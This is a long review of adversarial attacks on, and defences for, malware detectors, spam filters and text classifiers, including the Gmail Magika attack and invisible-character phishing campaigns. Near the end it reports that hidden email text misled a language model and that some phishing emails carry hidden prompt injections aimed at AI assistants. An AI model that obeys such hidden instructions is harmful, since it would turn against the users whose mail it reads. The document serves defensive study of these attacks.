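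So far, certified accuracy is low. On AG-News, the classifier labelled 74.8% of the original texts correctly, but LipsLev could certify correct answers for only 38.8% against any one-character edit and 13.9% against any two. These figures are low partly because LipsLev fails to certify some texts on which the classifier is robust. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues tried every possible one-character edit, up to 85,686 per text, the classifier still labelled 62.1% of the texts correctly under every edit. This check took about 29 seconds per text, compared with a hundredth of a second for LipsLev.

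LipsLev works only for convolutional networks, and it was tested on ones with a single convolutional layer. Transformers have no comparable limit on how fast their output can change, and most group characters into larger tokens first, which complicates the calculation further.

Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, certify a malware detector in feature space. The detector represents each program as 2,381 numbers. The method randomly sets some groups of features to zero, adds noise to some of the others and takes a vote. In a worked example, the certified radius is a straight-line distance of 0.23 between feature vectors.

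This figure has no fixed equivalent in bytes. Unless the features are rescaled, adding one item to a count moves the vector by 1, which already exceeds the figure. The proof is also doubtful, because its formula comes from research on images and assumes random noise on every input number, but Giri and colleagues add noise to only a tenth of the features they keep. Their tests on rewritten malware don't resolve this doubt, because even the unprotected detector caught 99.8% of it.

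*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* takes a different approach and does without a radius. The detector uses only features that an attacker can increase but not easily reduce, such as the number of sections in a file or the number of functions it imports. Its score can never fall when one of these features rises. If P is a program and P′ is any program an attacker can make from it with the permitted changes, then

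s(P) ≥ τ implies s(P′) ≥ τ

An attacker can add two million bytes and the program will still be flagged. This guarantee covers only a list of permitted changes, and an attacker who has the source code may be able to make others, such as removing incriminating parts. The guarantee also rules out many useful features, such as the share of a file taken up by a certain byte value, which falls when an attacker adds other bytes. The paper proposes 40 suitable features, whereas common detectors use thousands, and it notes that an earlier detector of this type lost a good deal of accuracy.

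The approach suits malware because adding harmless content does not make a program less malicious. It would not work for film reviews, where a classifier must be able to lower its "positive" score when someone adds the word "not".

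## How do defences exploit the limits on an attacker?

A certified radius treats all edits of the same size alike, although an attacker can use only some of them. A defender who knows what an attacker can't change can build a classifier that relies on that limit.

### Merging interchangeable items

A synonym swap works only if the classifier treats the two words differently. Synonym encoding removes that difference by grouping words with similar meanings and replacing each word with its group's representative before the text reaches the classifier. The classifier is also trained on texts in this form. If "terrible" and "horrific" share a group, "terrible acting, terrible plot" and "horrific acting, horrific plot" become the same input, so the swap that helped the genetic attack fool an LSTM has no effect.

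If E is the encoder and f the classifier, then

E(x) = E(x′) implies f(E(x)) = f(E(x′))

This defence covers any number of swaps, as long as each stays within a group. The groups are hard to choose. "Poor" can mean "bad" or "broke", but if all three words share a group, the classifier can't tell a bad restaurant from a bankrupt one. If "broke" is in a different group, an attacker can still replace it with "poor". Tests can also overstate how well the defence works if the defender builds the groups from the same word vectors that the attack uses to find synonyms.

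In their 2019 paper on defences, Rosenberg and colleagues applied a similar idea to API calls and called it sequence squeezing:

1. Learn an embedding for each of the 314 monitored calls from the training traces.
2. Merge the two closest calls or groups, and repeat until 157 groups remain.
3. Replace each call in a trace with the most central call in its group.
4. Score the original trace and the squeezed one with the same classifier. If the two scores differ by more than a threshold, flag the program as adversarial.

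The threshold was 0.18, the largest difference that squeezing caused for any training trace. The method merged, for example, *GetUserNameA* and *GetUserNameW*, two versions of the same call. With a third as many groups as calls, it merged unrelated calls and accuracy fell by 7%. With two-thirds as many, it caught 5% fewer of the altered programs.

The attacks in this study only inserted calls, so squeezing did not undo them as synonym encoding undoes a swap. Instead, it replaced each inserted call with its group's representative. The attack chose the original call for its effect on the classifier, and the representative may not have the same effect. The resulting difference between the classifier's scores before and after squeezing can reveal the attack.

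### Six defences for call traces

Rosenberg and colleagues compared squeezing with five other defences for an LSTM that reads call traces. Several of these rely on a different limit on the attacker:

- *Nearest neighbour* gives a trace the score of the most similar training trace, on the assumption that the attacker has changed little.
- *Sequence generation* works similarly, but compares the trace with 400 artificial ones.
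- *An ensemble* averages the scores of nine LSTMs. In some versions each LSTM reads a different stretch of the trace, so a change in one place affects only some of them.
- *Adversarial signatures* are runs of five calls that occur in altered malware but not in benign programs. They exploit the fact that inserted calls often don't fit their surroundings.
- *Adversarial training* adds altered malware, correctly labelled, to the training data.

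The table shows the share of altered programs that evaded detection. An adaptive attack is one whose designer knows the defence. The ensemble's figures are for the version that did best against adaptive attacks.

| Defence | White-box attack | Black-box attack | Adaptive attack | Accuracy on unaltered programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99.99% | – | 91.8% |
| Sequence squeezing | 13.0% | 51.4% | 61.2% | 90.8% |
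| Nearest neighbour | 11.2% | 43.9% | 88.3% | 87.9% |
| Sequence generation | 49.5% | 42.6% | 86.8% | 64.6% |
| Ensemble | 13.7% | 43.2% | 72.8% | 92.2% |
| Adversarial signatures | 24.6% | 24.6% | 88.4% | 91.8% |
| Adversarial training | 51.7% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 91.8% |

Rosenberg and colleagues say in summary that their defences cut the attack's effectiveness from 99.9% to 15%. That is roughly right for the best defences against the white-box attack, but no defence reduced the black-box attack's effectiveness below 24.6%. The 15% and 24.6% figures come from attacks that were not adapted to the defence. Against adaptive attacks, squeezing worked best, but 61% of the altered programs still evaded detection.

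A defence can even help an attacker who breaks the assumptions behind it. When Rosenberg and colleagues added large numbers of random calls, 59% of the altered programs got past the nearest-neighbour defence, compared with 23% for the undefended LSTM. With so many added calls, the closest training trace was often that of a benign program.

Squeezing roughly doubles the time needed to classify a program, while the ensemble takes nine times as long. Squeezing also raised the false-alarm rate only from 0.89% to 0.99%.

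Rosenberg and colleagues argue that blocking 85% of attacks is valuable against an attacker who needs one particular program to get through. They consider an attacker with a collection of malware less realistic, but if such an attacker had ten programs, each with an independent 15% chance of getting through, at least one would succeed about 80% of the time.

### When additions can't lower the score

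A defender can exploit attackers' reliance on additions with a monotonic classifier. Like the detector with 40 features described earlier, it has a malware score that never falls when a feature is added. For a call trace, this means

s(x) ≤ s(x′) whenever x is a subsequence of x′

A detector that adds up weights shows how this can work. Its score is

s(x) = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ

where xᵢ is 1 if the program has feature i and 0 if it doesn't. Adding a feature changes the score by its weight, so if no weight is negative, no addition can lower the score. In the earlier example with four Android features, the attacker evaded detection by adding B, which had a weight of −4. A monotonic detector would give B a weight of zero, and adding it would achieve nothing.

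The argument extends to MalConv, which keeps only each filter's strongest response. Adding bytes to the end of a file can't weaken that response, so the score can't fall if the later layers have no negative weights.

Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, trained MalConv with non-negative weights and attacked it by adding unused content to 1,000 malicious files. The attack succeeded on 95.4% of files against the ordinary MalConv and on 0.6% against the non-negative version. When a file is short, MalConv fills the rest of its input with a special padding value, which the network had learned to treat as slightly malicious. The few successful attacks worked because the added content replaced some of this padding, and random bytes worked just as well.

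This protection reduced accuracy on unaltered files from 94.1% to 89.4%, almost entirely because the share of malware missed rose from 2.8% to 11.2%. A monotonic detector can't use evidence that a program is harmless, so it flags a program only when there is enough evidence of harm.

The features also have to be monotonic. In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) examined 13 categories of features to see which ones an attacker could easily change, and in which direction. They kept imported functions, because a program can easily import more but may need the ones it has. They reversed the feature for a digital signature from a trusted company, so that it records the signature's absence, because an attacker can easily remove such a signature but would struggle to obtain one.

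On programs that appeared after its training data, the detector caught an average of 61.9% of the malware with a false-alarm rate of 1.0%, compared with 74.6% and 0.9% for an ordinary classifier with all the features.

Much of this loss is avoidable. Incer and colleagues also tried flagging a program if either classifier considered it malicious. With both classifiers set to raise fewer false alarms, they together caught 73% of the malware at a false-alarm rate of about 1%. The monotonic classifier, which an attacker limited to easy changes could not evade, accounted for 56 of those percentage points. The other 17 points remained open to attack.

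Microsoft has used a similar arrangement in its antivirus product since late 2018, running monotonic models alongside its ordinary classifiers. It acknowledges that the monotonic models detect less malware overall.

### Combining the two ideas

A monotonic classifier doesn't protect against replacements. Suppose a detector counts two interchangeable calls separately. Replacing one with the other reduces one count by 1 and raises the other by 1, so the score may fall. If the detector adds the two counts together, the replacement doesn't change the total, and adding calls can only raise it.

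*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* applies this in a method called ERDALT. Its first layer learns from example attacks how to combine features so that none of the observed changes lowers the result. A monotonic network then classifies the combined features. The paper tested each part on 200 malicious programs with eight existing attacks, each limited to 60 seconds. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a random malicious program a higher score than a random benign one.

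| Detector | AUC on unaltered programs | Programs that withstood every attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotonic network only | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Combining layer only | 94.3% | 91.0% |
| Both | 93.0% | 96.0% |

The monotonic network alone was easier to evade than the ordinary one. Its guarantee did not apply because it used standard features, and the values of some of these fall when an attacker adds content. Adding the combining layer largely solved this problem.

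The paper also proves that any detector robust to a given set of changes can be rewritten as a monotonic one. The rewritten detector can use the original's verdict as a feature, with 1 for malicious and 0 for benign. Because the original is robust, no permitted change can turn a 1 into a 0, so this feature never falls. The theorem doesn't help a defender find good features, since it starts from a detector that is already robust.

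ERDALT's guarantee holds only if the defender knows every change an attacker can make and each change affects the features of every program in the same way. The second condition is doubtful, because Pierazzi and colleagues showed that the same addition can have different side effects in different apps. The test was also short, at one minute per attack.

### Order, and why text is harder

Sequence models depend on order, which makes monotonicity difficult to achieve. If a detector looks for call A directly followed by call B, an attacker can remove that feature by adding a harmless call between them. Incer and colleagues left out short runs of API calls because they could not fit them into the monotonic model.

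Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2018), in *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection*, avoided this problem by discarding most of the information about order. Their model records which event types and details, such as file names, appear together on a line of a program's log. New lines can add to these connections but can't remove any, and every later step preserves this property.

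On complete logs, the best monotonic version had an AUC of 0.9938, compared with 0.999998 for the ordinary model. This means the monotonic model ranked about 6,200 in every million pairs of programs wrongly, while the ordinary model ranked about 2 wrongly. The monotonic model was far better at judging programs while they ran. An ordinary model's score can rise and fall as new log lines arrive, so a benign program may briefly look malicious. When Chistyakov and colleagues used each program's highest score during the run, the ordinary model's AUC fell to 0.51, about the same as guessing, while the monotonic model's stayed at 0.9938. The monotonic model flagged one ransomware program after about 350 events, early enough to save the remaining files.

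Text has no general equivalent because, as the earlier example of "not" showed, an addition can correctly change a review's label.

Spam is a partial exception, because adding ordinary words to an advertisement doesn't make it legitimate. Fleshman and colleagues tested two spam filters that classify emails by the words they contain. Adding seven well-chosen words got every spam message past one filter, and four were enough for the other. With non-negative weights, the same attack never succeeded, but accuracy on the two collections fell from 96.5% to 82.6% and from 99.7% to 93.6%.

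Even for spam, the protection works only against additions. A spammer can often replace an incriminating word with a synonym and still sell the product, and most of the text attacks described earlier replace words.

### Training on altered inputs

Adversarial training can be used in both fields because it doesn't require the classifier to have a special structure. The defender alters training inputs to fool the classifier, then trains it to give them their correct labels. In the standard form, this becomes a contest between two goals:

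min over θ of the average of [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In adversarial training, the inner step searches for the permitted change δ to each input x that causes the greatest loss L. The outer step adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce that loss. This can take eight to ten times as much computation as ordinary training. Producing the altered examples once and retraining the model on them takes less computation.

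The set S should describe what a real attacker can do, but Dyrmishi and colleagues found that realistic examples took 3.8 to 22,650 times as long to produce as unrealistic ones. They therefore asked whether training a classifier on the unrealistic ones would protect it against realistic attacks.

The experiments covered three kinds of classifier, and only the text classifier was a sequence model. It was the transformer DistilBERT, trained on DeepWordBug's misspellings or TextFooler's synonym swaps. The detector for botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, was an ordinary neural network that takes statistics about internet traffic as input. The Windows malware detector was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. For botnets and malware, the unrealistic attack was PGD, which repeats small gradient steps on the features. The realistic attack for botnets was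 FENCE, which keeps traffic statistics consistent with each other. For malware it was AIMED, which alters real program files and checks in a sandbox that they still work.

The table shows how often each classifier was right under the realistic attack. For text, this was TextFooler.

| Classifier and data | No hardening | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
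| Text: film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Text: offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Text: news topics | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Botnet: Neris | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet: Rbot | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet: Virut | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

Training on unrealistic examples gave complete protection for botnet traffic, some for text and almost none for malware. Producing four times as many examples did not improve the results for text or malware. Making the malware features obey written rules about valid files did not help either. Every example from one such attack followed the rules, but training on them left accuracy at 75.8%.

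Dyrmishi and colleagues explain these differences by the direction and size of the changes. They measured direction by cosine similarity, and size by how far an attack moved an input compared with the distance to the nearest genuine example of the class it was imitating:

aggressiveness = distance(original, altered) / distance(original, nearest example of the other class)

For malware, the changes made by AIMED and PGD had a similarity of only 0.39, and AIMED's aggressiveness was 42.26 compared with PGD's 0.02. Training on PGD's examples therefore gave the classifier little information about the region where the real attack, AIMED, ended up. For botnet traffic, the corresponding similarity was between 0.88 and 0.97.

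But direction and size can't be the whole explanation. Similarity was also high for text, at 0.89 and 0.92, and the sizes matched better than for botnets. Yet training on misspellings gave only partial protection. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that TextFooler's examples were more spread out, so the misspellings left some areas uncovered. In the botnet data they examined most closely, both attacks relied mainly on the same feature, the number of bytes sent from one port. A weakness concentrated in one feature should be easier to fix than one spread across a language. The study can't separate these causes because it covers only three domains and three different models.

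The term "realistic" is also generous for text attacks. Dyrmishi and colleagues count TextFooler as realistic because it replaces words with synonyms, but readers found most of its texts suspicious, and some of its swaps change the correct label. Training a classifier on texts that still carry their old, now incorrect labels would teach it to make mistakes.

The malware results in the table may not hold as well against other attacks, because Dyrmishi and colleagues tested the hardened detector only against AIMED, the attack used to train it. For text, training on TextFooler also raised accuracy against another synonym attack, PWWS, from 12.2% to 27.5% on film reviews.

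Recent malware studies suggest that training a detector to resist attacks requires varied examples and correct labels. *REPLICANT* found that training on more varied Android malware gave better protection against an attacker the detector had not seen, though it reduced performance on ordinary apps at first. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) found that training on correctly labelled adversarial malware made two sets of classifiers harder to evade, while mislabelled malware of the same kind did serious damage.

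Correct labels are harder to guarantee for text because a defender who alters a review may need a person to check whether its sentiment has changed.

### Why defences need adaptive tests

An attack can fail against a defence because few inputs can fool the defended classifier, or because the attack searched for them in the wrong place. If the attack was designed for the original classifier, its failure doesn't show which explanation is right, because it searches for that classifier's mistakes and the defence may have changed which inputs are misclassified without reducing their number.

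An adaptive attack is a fairer test because it looks for inputs that fool the whole system, including the defence. It is also closer to what malware authors do. According to Microsoft, attackers commonly test new versions of their malware against antivirus products and keep changing it until the products fail to detect it.

PAD defends Android malware detectors by adding a second model that looks for signs of tampering. It trains both models on a mixture of attacks. Li and colleagues reported that their best version was right at least 83.45% of the time under 27 attacks, some of them adaptive. An attack that imitated several benign apps was more successful, so how robust a defence appears can depend heavily on which attacks are used to test it. PAD reduced accuracy on unaltered apps by less than 2.16 percentage points.

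Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, tested the same defence with a stronger adaptive attack designed for yes/no features. The attack succeeded 36.3% of the time with fewer than ten changed features, 89.8% with up to 50 and 94.6% with no limit. It succeeded more than 90% of the time with fewer than ten changes against four other defences that added a tampering detector.

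Adversarial training still helped somewhat in these tests by forcing the attacker to make more changes. But Jafari and Shameli-Sendi altered only feature vectors and did not build the corresponding apps. Some vectors may match no working app, so the success rates could overstate the danger. However, the rates are strong evidence against the original estimate of the defence's strength, since Li and colleagues had also tested it mainly on feature vectors.

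A well-known attack can be too weak to test a defence. *RoMA* (2025), a study of adversarial training for models that trace malware to its source, found that one standard attack succeeded less than 5% of the time against every adversarially trained model. The researchers took this as a sign that the attack was ineffective against such models and relied mainly on a different attack.

Text defences can also fail against attacks that appear after them, as SHIELD did against *SEP-Attack*.

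Certified defences and monotonic classifiers depend less on testing against attacks, because a proof covers every attack within its stated limits, including adaptive ones. Other defences need to be tested against attackers with realistic resources. For example, Nasr and colleagues report a 75% gain in robustness for part of Gmail's malware filter, even against attackers who could train their own models with exactly the same process.

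## Do these attacks work on systems in use?

Most of the success rates so far come from laboratory tests in which an attack had to fool only one model. A deployed system usually combines several models, fixed signatures, behavioural monitoring and human reviewers, and an attacker may have to get past all of them.

An attack's success rate against one model is a poor guide to how often malware reaches a victim, because the malware may also have to get past other defences. Suppose an altered program fools a classifier 90% of the time, passes a signature check 50% of the time and escapes behavioural monitoring 20% of the time. If these chances are independent, it gets past all three 9% of the time. In practice they often aren't. Content added to mislead the classifier may trigger a tampering check, while well-hidden code may defeat two layers at once.

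*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes how Facebook arranges its defences against spam. The first layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that send many queries. Every layer combines machine learning with other techniques, and deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The system's response depends on several layers and is not immediate. A spammer would therefore struggle to learn whether changing a word had helped, which is information TextFooler needs at every step.

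### One weak component in Gmail

An extra component can also create a weakness if it decides which check a file receives, because an attacker may only have to fool that component. Nasr and colleagues, who all then worked for Google, studied such a case in Gmail.

Running the most advanced scanners on every attachment would be slow and expensive, so Gmail works in three stages:

1. A fast check looks for signatures of known malware.
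2. If it finds none, one or more classifiers identify the file's type.
3. A scanner that specialises in that type examines the file.

One of the classifiers in the second stage is Magika, a convolutional network that recognises 113 file types. It reads 1,536 bytes from the beginning, middle and end of a file and helps decide where the file goes next, but it does not detect malware itself. If it misclassifies a malicious PDF as a Windows program, the PDF goes to a scanner that checks for the wrong signs.

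Magika identified file types 12% better than the older rule-based tools, so Google could send 11% more files to its specialised scanners for malicious documents. But Magika's developers had not designed it to resist attacks, and they had invited researchers to look for adversarial examples.

Google had also published Magika, and Gmail used the same parameters as the public version, so an outsider could make a white-box attack on a component of Gmail without breaking into Google's systems.

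Nasr and colleagues first tested attacks without requiring that the altered files still open. Changing five bytes was enough to make Magika misclassify about 90% of the files. They then tested seven common formats, allowing only changes that kept the file valid and its behaviour intact. Under this restriction, 13 bytes were enough for a 90% success rate, and the attack always succeeded when the number of bytes was unlimited. The search method came from research on language models, which shows that attack methods can transfer from text to files even though the constraints differ.

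These figures measure how often Magika chose the wrong file type. To test whether such errors could get malware delivered, the researchers altered one malicious PDF and sent it through Gmail to a second account of their own, and it arrived. They had chosen a PDF that popular antivirus scanners did not recognise, so the signature check was unlikely to stop it. Getting past Gmail's other rules for identifying files also left the PDF in a form that some recipients' computers might not open directly.

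One delivered file proves the weakness was real, but one case is not enough to estimate how often the whole attack would have worked. The researchers confirmed in isolated environments that the files in this demonstration were still harmful, but they did not check every format this way.

The researchers got the Gmail team's permission before testing the live service, and no malware went to anyone else. They then worked with Google's engineers on a defence, and the attacks they describe no longer work against Gmail. They have not released their attack code to the public, though universities can ask for it.

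### A defence that depends on a secret

The simplest response would have been to retrain Magika and keep the new version private. An attacker could still use a substitute model to prepare files, and those with ten changed bytes fooled the private version 35% of the time. Attackers could do much better by training several substitutes and looking for changes that fooled all of them.

Adversarial training was less useful here than in some of the studies described earlier. Training on attacks of up to 10 bytes reduced Magika's accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training on attacks of up to 15 bytes reduced it to below 90%. On a service as large as Gmail, even a small drop in accuracy affects millions of users. Once an attacker changed more bytes than the training had covered, nearly every attack succeeded.

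The defence that Google adopted scrambles the bytes with a secret key before they reach the network. It uses a single round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally applies many. With full encryption, the smallest change to a file would make the input look completely different, and the network could no longer learn from it. One round leaves enough of the pattern for Magika to recognise file types. An attacker without the key can only train substitute models on differently scrambled bytes, so changes that fool those models are less likely to fool the real one. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file.

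| Version of Magika | What the attacker has | Bytes changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, files must stay valid | The exact model | 13 | 90% |
| Retrained and kept private | One substitute | 10 | 35% |
| Scrambled with a secret key | 512 substitutes | 50 | 20% |

Scrambling accounts for only part of the fall from 90% to 20%. Attackers had the exact model before the change but only imitations of it afterwards, and keeping the model secret made the attack much harder even without scrambling. An attacker who obtained the key and the model's parameters could still attack the model directly, and one who could send a very large number of test files might also succeed. Changing enough bytes at random can still cause errors.

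Nasr and colleagues wanted to stop Magika from being the easiest part of the system to attack, rather than to make it impossible to fool.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers use simple tactics against systems with machine learning, and that security teams have therefore given little priority to defences against the attacks researchers study. They wrote their paper in response to a research seminar in Germany in July 2022, where participants from industry kept telling academics that "real attackers guess". In a survey presented there, people who worked with machine learning were also unconcerned about attacks on their models.

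A search of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or the use of gradients. This is only weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, because the database can contain only incidents that somebody noticed and reported. An attack that got past a malware detector unnoticed would not appear in it.

Apruzzese and colleagues then obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords or money. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 pages, which went to human experts. The great majority were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small set of the others, and their project page has screenshots of 100 evasive pages. These pages used tricks that had been known for decades.

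This is better evidence because it comes from a system in use, and it shows that old tricks still cause trouble for a modern detector. But the sample contained only pages that the detector could not classify confidently. A well-optimised attack could make a detector confident that a phishing page was harmless, and the company would not have sent that page to its experts. The finished page also doesn't show whether its maker found the change by guessing, testing pages against a detector or computing gradients.

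A stronger argument is that attackers have no reason to choose a sophisticated method if an easier one achieves the same goal. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the teams that finished first and third relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners used 320 queries and were the last to submit, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first. The ranking rewarded teams for using few queries, but a criminal might care more about saving time.

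Research papers rarely measure the money and human work an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks against machine learning among 1,549 published at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted the human work. Of the 88 papers, 78 considered only deep learning, although an attacker may face much more than that, as Facebook's system shows.

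The title of their paper is stronger than their conclusion. They end their presentation by asking again whether real attackers compute gradients, and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

Later papers have repeated the claim more often than they have tested it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which is about detecting intruders in network traffic, cites Apruzzese and colleagues on the lack of evidence that any attacker has used gradients. It also gives a practical reason why attackers would not use them, which is that outsiders normally have neither the model's parameters nor a way to query it. That reason did not apply to Magika, whose parameters were public.

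*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examines supposedly real attacks, most of them from ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It finds that some would not achieve anything a real attacker wanted. Others were carried out by academics on working products without malice, so it was unclear who would attack those products maliciously.

The Gmail experiment partly fits that last description, because researchers ran it with permission and do not report that any criminal had used the same method. But the motive is much clearer, since criminals already send malware by email.

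Nasr and colleagues accept that there are very few known cases of real attackers using gradients, and that this is usually explained by the existence of easier methods. They argue that whether easier methods exist depends on the system. Disguising malware from a specialised scanner normally takes a lot of skilled work. In Gmail, an attacker could avoid that work by misleading the file-type classifier, using published methods and a model that anyone could download.

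They also point out that an attacker could work without gradients by trying random changes and keeping those that help. So even if the sceptics are right about gradients, systems may still be vulnerable to small, deliberately chosen changes.

Despite the sceptical paper's title, both groups want researchers to study whole systems and to judge a defence by how much it raises the attacker's costs. Apruzzese and colleagues also see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are the most common. Google's secret key is a defence of this kind.

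No one knows how often people outside laboratories use these methods. The Gmail study shows that a criminal could have had good reason to use them, but the sceptics' evidence suggests that most criminals manage without them.

### What spammers and phishers do

Email provides the best recent evidence on text filters. According to several accounts published by security companies, spammers and phishers mostly hide content in their messages. None of the accounts describes a search for synonyms like those in TextFooler or BERT-Attack.

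A sender can hide text in an email because the email's source code can contain text that the recipient's screen never displays. A filter that reads the source code will read that text too. A person can see every edit to a text only if they and the classifier read the same thing. When they don't, a sender can change the classifier's input a great deal without changing a word of the message the victim sees, much as a malware author can add bytes that have no effect on what a program does.

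Microsoft (2026) found a large example while searching for emails with invisible characters, which attackers can use to hide instructions for AI assistants. On 9 February 2026, the number of matching emails jumped from about 21,000 a day to more than 1.3 million, and it later peaked at 2.37 million. Almost all were phishing emails that offered business loans. In the emails Microsoft examined, the senders had used the characters to break up words such as "funding", rather than to hide instructions, so that a filter looking for those words would not find them. A filter that splits text into tokens could also receive unfamiliar fragments in place of a word it had learned to associate with fraud.

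The trick had become well known through research on AI security, though spammers have long used other invisible characters for the same purpose. It seems to have achieved little against Microsoft. Filtering layers that did not depend on detecting the characters, such as checks on the sender's reputation and the links, flagged more than 99% of the emails. Another layer extracts the text from an image of the message as it appears to the recipient.

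The characters are so rare in ordinary email that defenders could treat them as a strong warning sign. At first, Microsoft's check also flagged harmless messages containing the flag emojis of England, Scotland or Wales, which use the same characters, but this was easy to correct.

Microsoft was assessing its own product. On the busiest day, 1% of the emails would have been about 24,000, and Microsoft does not state how many of the remainder reached an inbox. It also does not compare the altered emails with the same emails without the characters, so its figures do not show whether the trick made any difference.

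ActiveCampaign, the marketing service the senders used to distribute the emails, tested this on its own moderation system and reports that the characters did not change the verdicts. But the verdicts could have been wrong both with and without the characters, and the campaign went out through its service for months. The senders largely stopped using the characters after 15 May and carried on without them, so the characters were evidently not essential to their business.

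Other senders add whole passages of hidden text. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) describes more than a million phishing emails since April that promised gift cards or expiring reward points. Their code contained invisible stories and notes full of harmless words such as "puppy" and "book". Older filters add up the suspicious words in a message, and the extra text was meant to dilute them. The same idea defeated the two spam filters that Fleshman and colleagues tested in 2018.

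According to Barracuda, the hidden text can also mislead large language models, which often receive an email's code without any indication of which parts the recipient can see. Senders can also use language models to write a different harmless story for every email at almost no cost, so a filter has no repeated passage to recognise.

Barracuda, which sells email protection, counted emails that it had detected, so the million emails show how popular the technique is but not how well it works. *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026), a summary in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes the emails as bypassing AI-based filters. However, an AI system wrote the summary, which does not represent the OECD's official view, and Barracuda's report gives no success rate to support it.

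Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, tracked hidden text in emails from March 2024 to July 2025. It found hidden content far more often in spam and other malicious emails than in legitimate ones. Some legitimate emails also hide content, for example to fit different screen sizes, so hidden content alone does not prove that an email is malicious.

One of its examples shows how an attack on one component can affect the rest of a filter, as in Gmail. An English phishing email contained hidden French words, which confused the part of Microsoft's filter that identifies a message's language. If later checks depend on the language, the filter may then apply the wrong ones.

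Cisco Talos also gave the code of a phishing email to GPT-4o mini, a small language model. A little hidden text changed how the model described the email's tone, from neutral to positive. In a second test, the model said the email's purpose was to schedule a meeting, though it had previously recognised that the email asked the recipient to act. The tests used one email and a model that was not part of a real filter, so they show only what could go wrong in a carelessly built system. Cisco Talos calls the effect of hidden text on email defences "underexplored".

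*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on phishing emails that carry hidden instructions for AI assistants as well as a message for the human reader. The instructions are meant to control what an assistant does with the email rather than change a classifier's label, but they exploit the same difference between an email's code and what appears on screen.

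These accounts support the view that most attackers guess, at least in email. The senders' methods take little effort, need no access to the filter and can be applied to millions of messages at once. The reports can't rule out more careful attacks, because a security company can count only the messages it recognises, and a well-chosen synonym in a few emails would be much harder to spot than an invisible character in a million emails.

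None of the three companies that reported these campaigns says what share of the altered messages reached their targets only because they were altered. This is the most useful missing figure, and an outsider could not easily measure it without sending phishing emails through a working filter.

There is even less public evidence about deployed moderation and fraud filters. The altered spellings collected in *NoisyHate* show that people on social media disguise words, but not how often this gets a message past a platform's filter. Apruzzese and colleagues' account of Facebook's spam defences describes the layers but doesn't report how many attacks each one stops. There are no published success rates for attacks on these systems to compare with the high rates found in laboratory studies.
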